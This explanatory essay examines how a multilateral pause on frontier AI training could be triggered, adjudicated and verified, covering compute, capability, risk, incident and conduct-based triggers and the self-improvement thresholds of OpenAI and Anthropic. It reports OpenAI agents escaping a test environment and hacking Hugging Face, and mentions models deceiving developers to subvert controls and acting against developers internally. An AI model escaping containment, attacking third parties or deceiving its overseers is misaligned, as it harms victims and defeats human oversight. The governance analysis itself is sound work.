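# Verifying a multilateral pause on frontier AI training: who decides whether a trigger has been met

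## Why a shared pause on AI training is being discussed, and what it would require

A multilateral pause on frontier AI training is a proposed agreement in which several governments and AI companies would temporarily stop training AI models more capable than the ones they already have. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached. No such agreement exists. In a conditional pause, the parties would carry on as usual until a trigger, a danger condition defined in the agreement, was found to have been met. An adjudicator, the person or body whose finding binds all parties, would decide whether it had been met. A finding that it had would require companies and governments to give up work they regard as vital, and the adjudicator would probably have to make that finding on incomplete evidence.

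### Training, internal use and release

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. A large run takes weeks or months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town. In further rounds of training, the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, and staff try to shape its behaviour. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. The rest is skilled labour, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, working out what to try next). Much of this work happens at small scale before the big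 run starts and leaves little trace outside the building.

A finished model can speed up work on its successor before any customer uses it, because employees usually get access first. Anthropic's chart of its own code output marks when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated that their output with that model was about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

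A rule that covers only one of training, internal use and release does not restrict the other two. A government that can only delay a release cannot control how the developer uses the model internally, or the next training run.

### What people have asked for since 2023

The oldest of the well-known proposals is the only one that asked companies to stop immediately. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the labs carried on. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian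 (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

The letter specified how long a pause should last but not what danger should trigger it. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that frontier developers coordinate pauses around tests for dangerous capabilities, differs on this point from earlier calls for a moratorium, as the paper notes. It also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though such wide agreement is easier to get when "sufficiently" is left undefined.

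The idea of a shared pause came back in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their more capable successors. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 4 June he and Marina Favaro set out the evidence in *When AI builds itself*, for the company's research institute. They wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that social institutions and alignment research (the work of making models reliably do what people intend) could keep up, but they did not ask anyone to stop. They thought a lab that paused alone would mostly change which lab was ahead. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier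 verifiably did the same.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately delaying the arrival of models with a given capability, and a pause is its strictest form. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause. OpenAI endorsed it as a company.

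OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to interrupt model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The decision did not bind OpenAI's rivals. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together, calling coordinated pacing "likely the only" kind of mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe.

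The most developed plan came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
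3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. They would begin with agreements that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, summarises it.

Amodei proposes that companies slow down enough to align and safeguard their models adequately, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He writes that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

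Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) had already raised the share sale in June. It also read *When AI builds itself* as a call on the major labs to decelerate or pause, which overstates what Favaro and Clark asked for. Even if Amodei is sincere, a company with a large financial stake in the timing of a pause is a poor candidate to decide alone when one begins.

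In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He still wanted a slowdown, and proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

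Amodei's position is just about consistent with the offer Anthropic published in June. That offer depended on verification systems that nobody has built, and "infeasible" may mean only that. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the offer. The worry about authoritarian states is an objection to a pause that only democracies keep, but a much weaker one to a pause that China verifiably keeps too. The lost benefits are an objection to any pause, but also to slowing down, which Amodei supports. Anyone hoping to bring Anthropic into a conditional pause would need to know which objection matters most.

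Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that they held the first one in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During President Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The official Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does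 not mention slowing or stopping training.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. He also said American labs needed to keep their lead. That same week, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts the next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments might one day use this channel to report that a trigger had been met, but so far they have not announced any trigger.

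### The five parts of an agreement

Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The parties would also have to agree on what they must stop doing and how each can check on the others.

Deciding what the agreement should restrict is harder than it sounds. The 2023 letter drew its line at training models more powerful than GPT-4, which made sense when a very large training run was the main way to get a better model. That line would now miss a good deal of relevant research. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about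 $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But $18,000 is a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run costs, and a ban on large runs alone would not cover this kind of research. The parties could therefore end such a pause with much better training methods than they had at the start. A wider ban would cover those experiments, but also some of the safety research that the pause is supposed to make time for.

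A pause agreement needs both a defined trigger and a named adjudicator to decide whether it has been met. If the agreement states a condition but names nobody to apply it, each party decides for itself whether it must stop, which is close to what each can do already. An agreement that names a trusted panel but defines no condition would commit the parties to stopping for whatever the panel may later find alarming.

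Most of the technical work lies in checking compliance. Favaro and Clark say this is hard because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, the inputs have many innocent uses, and anyone who kept training in secret could take the lead. They distinguish detecting a violation from verifying that everyone has stopped, which is a higher standard, and find even detection much harder than it is with other technologies.

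A pause can be set to end on a date, as in 2023, or when a condition is met. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". That condition has the same difficulty as a trigger, since someone must judge when the bars exist. The terms for ending a pause also affect its start, because a government that sees no way out has a strong reason to resist the finding that would begin one.

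### Deciding that a trigger is met and checking that everyone has stopped

Suppose the parties had agreed to pause once AI models did most of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself* contains about as much public evidence on this as any company has offered, and the evidence is mixed. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also tested its models' judgement. At 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. The models improved on the human's move only about 20% of the time in a separate set of 127 moments when that move had been strong. Favaro and Clark concluded that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. But the trigger has been met if it is measured by who writes the code, and a reader who cared most about that measure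 could decide from the same figures that it was time to pause.

A disagreement about whether a trigger has been met would be about what the tests measure, whether they drew out the model's full ability, and how much risk the parties meant to accept when they wrote the trigger. Inspecting a data centre would not settle these questions. The evidence consists of test results, internal records and expert judgement, and most of it is held by the one or two companies with the most advanced models. A single model at one company could meet the trigger.

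If the adjudicator finds that the trigger has been met, inspectors must then check whether every party has stopped certain activities, including parties whose own models are far from the danger threshold. They need to know where the chips are, what jobs they are running, how much power the data centres draw, and whether anyone has undeclared computing power. None of this requires them to assess how dangerous the models are. The evaluator who found a model dangerous, meanwhile, may not know whether a second data centre is running elsewhere.

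The arms-control precedents help with only one of these jobs. Favaro and Clark mention the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles on a set timetable and inspected each other's sites. Nobody had to rule on whether the missiles had become dangerous enough to destroy, because the two governments had settled that by signing. A conditional pause postpones that argument until the parties have the most to lose by stopping. A party that doesn't want to stop can then keep every facility open to inspection and dispute the finding that the trigger has been met, which is easier than hiding a data centre.

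## What could trigger a pause

An unconditional pause doesn't require anyone to rule on a trigger, because the parties agree when they sign either to stop on a named date or to limit some activity from signing onward. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a fixed 10% cap on computing power for AI research and development. Inspectors would have to check that companies kept to the cap, which is difficult, but no one would have to decide whether AI had become dangerous. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 was also unconditional.

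A conditional pause requires someone to decide whether its trigger has been met. Lifland uses "conditional" for any slowdown that applies only while some condition holds, such as a capability level or the result of a risk assessment. One company might slow down while another did not, or the same company might slow down one week and not the next. A multilateral pause is harsher, because a finding about one company's model stops everyone. Lifland also describes "quasi-conditional" pacing, in which people adjust the pace without writing down beforehand what would make them do so. Governments that failed to agree on a trigger would probably end up doing this, and would then have to argue about the standard and the evidence at the same time.

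The main attraction of a conditional pause is that people who disagree about the danger can all sign it. A government that expects no dangerous self-improvement for decades would believe it was giving up nothing. The pause also comes when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them, which meets Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposal. The main weakness is that the parties may recognise the condition too late, and how likely that is depends on the kind of trigger.

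### Five kinds of trigger

Most of the experience with triggers comes from the thresholds in companies' own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body set up by leading developers. Its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares thresholds based on computing, capability and risk. A pause agreement could also use incidents or the conduct of other developers as triggers.

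| Kind of trigger | What somebody measures | Who has the evidence | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | The developer and whoever runs the data centre | Very little, once the parties have fixed a number and a counting rule |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, in tests or in real use | The developer and any testers it admits | Whether the tests fit the danger and drew out the model's full ability |
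| Risk estimate | The probability of a harm of a given size | Assessors who know both the model and its safeguards | Nearly everything |
| Incident | An event, such as the theft of a model or an escape from control | The developer, the victims, sometimes intelligence services | Whether AI caused it, and how serious it was |
| Conduct of others | Whether named developers have stopped, or started, some activity | Those developers | Whether a partial or unconfirmed stop counts |

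A computing threshold is the easiest trigger to apply. A common approximation puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of text fragments it reads. A model with a trillion values trained on 20 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An auditor with the training records can check that calculation, and two honest auditors should agree. But the result is a weak indicator of danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that better algorithms have allowed developers to build high-risk systems with less computing than people expected, so a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous models and catch some large harmless ones. It recommends computing thresholds at best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. That seems right for a pause too. An agreement to stop every training run at 10²⁷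 operations would amount to an unconditional cap.

Companies' policies most often use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testing for such a capability measures danger more directly than counting training operations and is easier than estimating the probability of harm, though it can miss how people would use the model in practice. In a variant that Meta adopted, the assessor starts with an unacceptable outcome, lists the ways a model might help someone cause it, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them. This requires knowing what a determined person could do without the model, which is itself hard to establish.

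If the trigger were a risk estimate, the parties would set a ceiling on the probability of some harm. Aviation regulators do this with failures per flight hour, but as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they have decades of records and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has either for frontier AI. One competent assessor could put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and another at one in fifty, and there might be no experiment that could settle the disagreement. Yet this trigger is the closest to what the parties care about, since a very capable model with excellent safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, provides for publishing partly redacted Risk Reports, which the company aims to have credible outsiders review. Reports like these could give an adjudicator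 a starting point, and some proposals would have outside assessors judge the estimated risk against a fixed ceiling.

### The self-improvement thresholds in numbers

The danger of AI self-improvement revived the idea of a pause, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for self-improvement. These thresholds show how much the judgment that a trigger has been met can depend on how the trigger is defined.

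OpenAI set a pause trigger for itself in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from 2025. If its AI reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The level has two indicators, either of which is enough. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is AI bringing about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months.

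If "several months" means six, then six months at five times the old pace would produce 30 months' worth of progress before the trigger fires, which one critic of the framework rounds up to about three years. That estimate holds only if the pace jumps straight from one to five and stays there. If the pace instead climbed steadily over a year, it would average three times the old pace, and OpenAI would gain another three years' worth of progress before the six months even began. The pause would then come after more than five years' worth of progress at the old pace, which may be too late to prevent what it was meant to prevent.

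The superhuman agent, meant as the earlier warning, is hardly an early sign because such a model would already do research better than the best humans. OpenAI also named no test for it. The acceleration is hard to measure too, because OpenAI did not define a generation or say how to match one release with another. The time in which better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result is one of the better-measured trends in the field, yet its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Allowing for errors of that size could shrink a claimed fivefold speed-up considerably. OpenAI would also be judging itself, since its safety report for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

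The same critic suggests instead halting when models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, about as long as a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference. The critic admits that two months is arbitrary. An adjudicator could at least apply the rule, if somebody builds enough tasks of that length and keeps them out of the training data.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Version 3 of its policy described this as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers pointed out could mean either twice as much progress in what models can do or researchers who are twice as productive. Anthropic added a clearer definition in version 3.1. By July 2026 the threshold had two parts, as paraphrased in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). It is met if Anthropic observes or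 expects overall capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from more computing or other inputs.

Cotra's arithmetic shows that the two readings differ widely. Models improve because training runs use more computing and because algorithms get better. If each used to supply half the progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better algorithms require computing for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder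 to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's rough guess for the labour gain needed by now is tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

Conversely, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4 and overall progress by only a fifth. If Anthropic had kept reading its threshold as doubled productivity, it would probably have crossed it by March 2026, when the median respondent in its staff poll estimated a fourfold gain in output. By the same calculation, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration would require algorithmic progress nine times as fast and about 80 times the labour. The model is too crude to trust that far out, but the gap between "twofold" and "fivefold" is clearly much larger than it sounds.

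The best evidence on whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure was 1.4 times when it included models from other labs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, gives METR's overall range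 as a 30% speed-up to a tripling.

Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the report and Anthropic's policy together and concluded that the company had already met it. Both readings are reasonable, because the middle of the estimate is at the threshold. METR's baseline may also differ from the threshold's, because METR compared the year to October 2026 with the previous 12 months, when AI may already have been helping. Anthropic redacted from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative, so an adjudicator would have had to choose between the two readings without it.

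The answer had few consequences in this case. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap. It does not require the company to stop training. If a treaty used the same wording to trigger a pause, a dispute over whether the true figure was 1.4 or 2 would determine whether companies in several countries had to shut down their largest projects. The lower number also didn't lead to an especially early finding. By the time METR published, Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one.

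### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a measure that leaves much less room for dispute. On the weekend after news that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

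Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one fragment at a time and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each fragment that in fact came next. Over *N* fragments, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* ).

A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were guessing at random among ten options. If it gave that fragment a probability of one in five, its perplexity would be 5. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and until now models that predicted text better have generally been more capable.

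This is a capability measure that an auditor could compute almost as mechanically as a count of operations. The passages must be new to the model, which could otherwise recite them from memory, and models that cut text into fragments of different sizes need a common unit, such as the score per character. The parties could settle these technical details once, in advance. The hard judgement would come afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether a lab's safeguards are good enough for the next level. OpenAI's proposal shifts much of the argument from whether a model is dangerous to whether its protections are adequate, and safety cases bring disputes of their own.

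A trigger based on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable, because perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards, can make it much better at long tasks even if its prediction of ordinary text stays the same or gets worse. A lab at the limit would have a strong incentive to use its computing for this kind of training, and might produce a dangerous model whose score is still within the limit. A developer could also easily game the test by making the model predict the test passages slightly worse.

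Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence on acceleration because it could have helped other developers, and a perplexity score would probably reveal much less. If rivals are willing to share their scores, perplexity may be more useful for an agreement than a better measure that they keep secret.

### What happened when researchers tested incident criteria

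Measuring models in advance is not the only way. The parties could wait for something to go wrong and treat the event as the trigger. Several laws already require companies to report AI incidents, and Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether criteria of this kind catch the incidents they are meant for. They first wrote their own set, borrowing from public health, finance and existing AI law. It was designed to show when an incident needs an international response, which is a lower bar than a pause. An assessor works through eight questions in order:

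1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the event involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or the developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
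5. What harm has it done, and does that reach level four or five on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it take international coordination?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

The assessor reaches one of three results: escalate, alert (share information or offer help) or discard. The team then tested the framework on ten real and structured cases, asking whether it would have been triggered in each, at which question, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts to see when the result would change.

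Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear role for AI, such as a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign. It worked less well for harm that builds up over time. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. Question 4 let the assessors consider the images together. Even then, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm from chatbots reached level four in any one category of the written scale, and the framework has no way to combine several level-three ratings. Gomez and colleagues still report that both cases were correctly escalated on severity, so the assessors seem to have relied on their overall judgement as well as the scale.

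Some harms are continuous. If chatbots harm a small share of users everywhere, every week, the answer to the cross-border questions is always yes. The trigger is then always met, or never met if the assessors decide to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires an agreed baseline, and an adjudicator would also need one to decide whether research had accelerated twofold.

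Existing laws would serve a pause worse than this framework. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but the developer who discovers the theft usually cannot see what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues read only one of the law's triggers as applying without confirmed harm: a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. The World Health Organization's rules work better, since they require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Question 3 copies that idea and is the most useful part of the framework for a pause.

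Somebody also has to notice the triggering event. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado write that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists found them. An adjudicator who relied on company reports would have missed these campaigns.

The study can't show how often such criteria would produce false alarms, because the team chose the ten cases for their variety and judged its own framework. A false alarm that stops frontier training in several countries would do far more harm than one that only leads to phone calls between governments, and after the second or third the parties would probably leave the agreement. An incident trigger for a pause would therefore have to be narrow, perhaps no wider than question 3.

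### Would the Hugging Face incident have triggered a pause?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. If a conditional pause agreement had been in force, the kind of trigger the parties had chosen would have almost entirely determined whether the pause began.

The break-in would not have triggered a computing threshold, because it did not change the number of operations used to train the models behind the agents.

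A capability threshold for self-improvement would not have been triggered either, since breaking into a company's systems doesn't show how fast AI research is going. A threshold for autonomous hacking very likely would have been. Testers often worry that they have failed to draw out a model's full ability, but once a model has hacked a real company, there is no doubt that it can. The parties would still need to have agreed that events outside the official tests count as evidence, and a company facing a halt might well insist that they don't.

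If the trigger were a risk estimate, the incident would have raised it, but nobody can say by how much. An assessor who had assumed OpenAI's containment would hold would have to raise their estimate a great deal, while one who had always expected escapes might hardly change theirs. OpenAI could also have fairly argued that the risk fell again once it had repaired the test environment.

An incident trigger fits best. Agents that leave their test environment and attack a third party appear to be outside their developer's control, and loss of control is grounds for immediate escalation in Gomez and colleagues' framework, whatever the damage. Yet Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to the case they classified as loss of control, an autonomous agent pursuing its own aims. If they did not consider that a clear loss of control, OpenAI's lawyers could surely have argued that this incident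 was not one either. Under SB 53, the outcome would have depended on whether the agents had caused physical injury or property damage, or had deceived OpenAI.

A trigger based on other developers' conduct would not have been met, because OpenAI's rivals kept training. A rival that had promised to stop if others stopped could have concluded that OpenAI's halt in training did not satisfy that condition, because it was temporary, unconfirmed and limited to one company.

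Cotra regards METR's report on acceleration as much bigger news about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack. If Cotra is right, an agreement that only an incident could trigger would have stopped frontier training worldwide after the attack in July, but not after the more important warning in November, which was a statistical estimate. This is a reason to write more than one kind of trigger into an agreement, although each added trigger gives the parties another finding to dispute.

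### Pledges to stop if others stop

Anthropic has offered to pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same, whether or not anyone has found a danger. A pledge can require a finding of danger, a finding that other developers have stopped, or both, and an adjudicator would need different evidence for each. If a pledge requires both, no developer bound by it has to pause until another has, even if everyone agrees that the danger is real.

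Pledges to stop once a rival has stopped may also never lead to a pause. If two companies each make this promise, both can keep it indefinitely while training at full speed, because neither has to stop first. For the pledges to produce a pause, the companies need a common date, an outsider who tells both to stop at the same moment, or one company willing to go first.

In late 2026, people argued over whether anyone should pause first. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that careful companies and countries must stop, and their employees quit, whether or not others keep racing. However, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out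 among themselves.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's case against companies stopping alone. Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that in a large share of the futures that go well, the race continues and careful companies handle it as best they can. Companies that had stopped and lost their safety-minded staff could not do this. Stopping alone therefore gives up that fallback in the hope of making a pause more likely, and Alexander doubts that it would. He thinks the strategy makes sense only for people who hold some combination of other beliefs, for instance that making AI safe during a race is close to hopeless, or that taking part in the race is wrong whatever the consequences.

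Mowshowitz accepts that the world needs a fallback, and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but thinks moderate forms of unilateral stopping might help the fallback too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is harsher in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes the fallback as good companies building dangerous AI as fast as they can so that they have time to make it safe before worse companies catch up. He argues that this is, in practice, the same as openly racing for dominance.

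The reply that matters most for triggers is *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), in which AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and moves people to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. It resumes training if the pause does not lead others to pause. A lab that can resume still has Alexander's fallback, although it may have lost some months of its lead.

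Irving also disputes the assumption that a conditional pledge asks less of a company than an unconditional decision to stop. To keep a promise to stop if others do, a board would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and Irving observes that companies tend not to act on such evidence. Anthropic's experience with its own threshold supports him. The company had full access to its own data and was still writing "may imminently meet" when Cotra thought it had crossed the threshold, and evidence about a competitor would be much weaker.

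Irving's plan does not remove the ambiguity. The lab that has stopped must still judge whether its pause is causing others to pause, or it cannot know when to resume. But it stays stopped while it finds out, whereas a company that has made a conditional pledge keeps training while it is unsure about its rivals. Under Irving's plan, rivals therefore have a real pause to respond to instead of a promise. Their response may depend on what the lab has stopped. A company that ended its large runs but continued its small experiments would have done the minimum Irving asks, and a rival that wanted proof of a complete halt could still refuse to follow.

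## A verified stop compared with advice to delay one release

A verified stop is a halt to defined development activities that outsiders can confirm every party is keeping. A rival that wants proof of a complete halt before it follows is asking for this. The measures companies have so far called pauses fall well short of it. Many were release delays, in which a developer postpones the release or use of one model but may continue its other development. A developer can delay a release on its own initiative or on an outside evaluator's advice, and occasionally a government orders a delay.

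| | Verified stop | Advice to delay one release |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Whatever the agreement lists, above all training more capable models | One model's release, and sometimes its use by staff |
| Developers bound | Every party, including those whose own models are harmless | At most the developer of that model |
| Obligation | Binding once the adjudicator finds that the trigger has been met | None, unless a government turns the advice into an order |
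| Duration | The same for all parties, under terms they agreed beforehand | As long as the developer chooses |
| Who can confirm it | Inspectors who can account for every party's computing power | Anyone can see that the model is not on sale, but only insiders can see whether staff use it |
| What ends it | A date or a finding named in the agreement | The developer's own judgement that it has fixed the problem |

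*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the simplest design for a checkable stop. Companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. Since no experiments would be allowed, auditors would not have to judge what any experiment was for. They would check that the customers were real and that the company was not buying AI-generated data from outside or training on records of customers' use. Companies could still stockpile training data before the rule took effect, and engineers could still find more efficient ways to run the old models. The group thinks the US government could impose such a pause at home with little preparation. In a pause between countries that had not prepared, each might at first have to switch off most of its chips.

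One model's failed test can also lead to a stop that covers all developers. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer pause certain research and development when its model fails a set of evaluations. The other developers would hear of the result and pause their related work, and all would resume only when they reached certain safety thresholds. This would be a verified stop if inspectors confirmed that the others had stopped. If the first developer only held back the one model and no one else paused, it would be a release delay.

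### What continues while a model is held back

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos throughout one of the best-known release delays so far. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, they got the first version on 24 February. Four months later, some outside partners had access but the company had still not released the model to the public. Judging by the staff poll in March, the company's research probably sped up during the delay.

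A model can also endanger outsiders before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that employees could misuse a powerful model, that the model could act against its developer's intentions while working inside the company, and that a thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model. METR therefore wanted developers to disclose how they decide to train larger models and how they limit the risks of internal use. It also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers so that the public could trust these disclosures.

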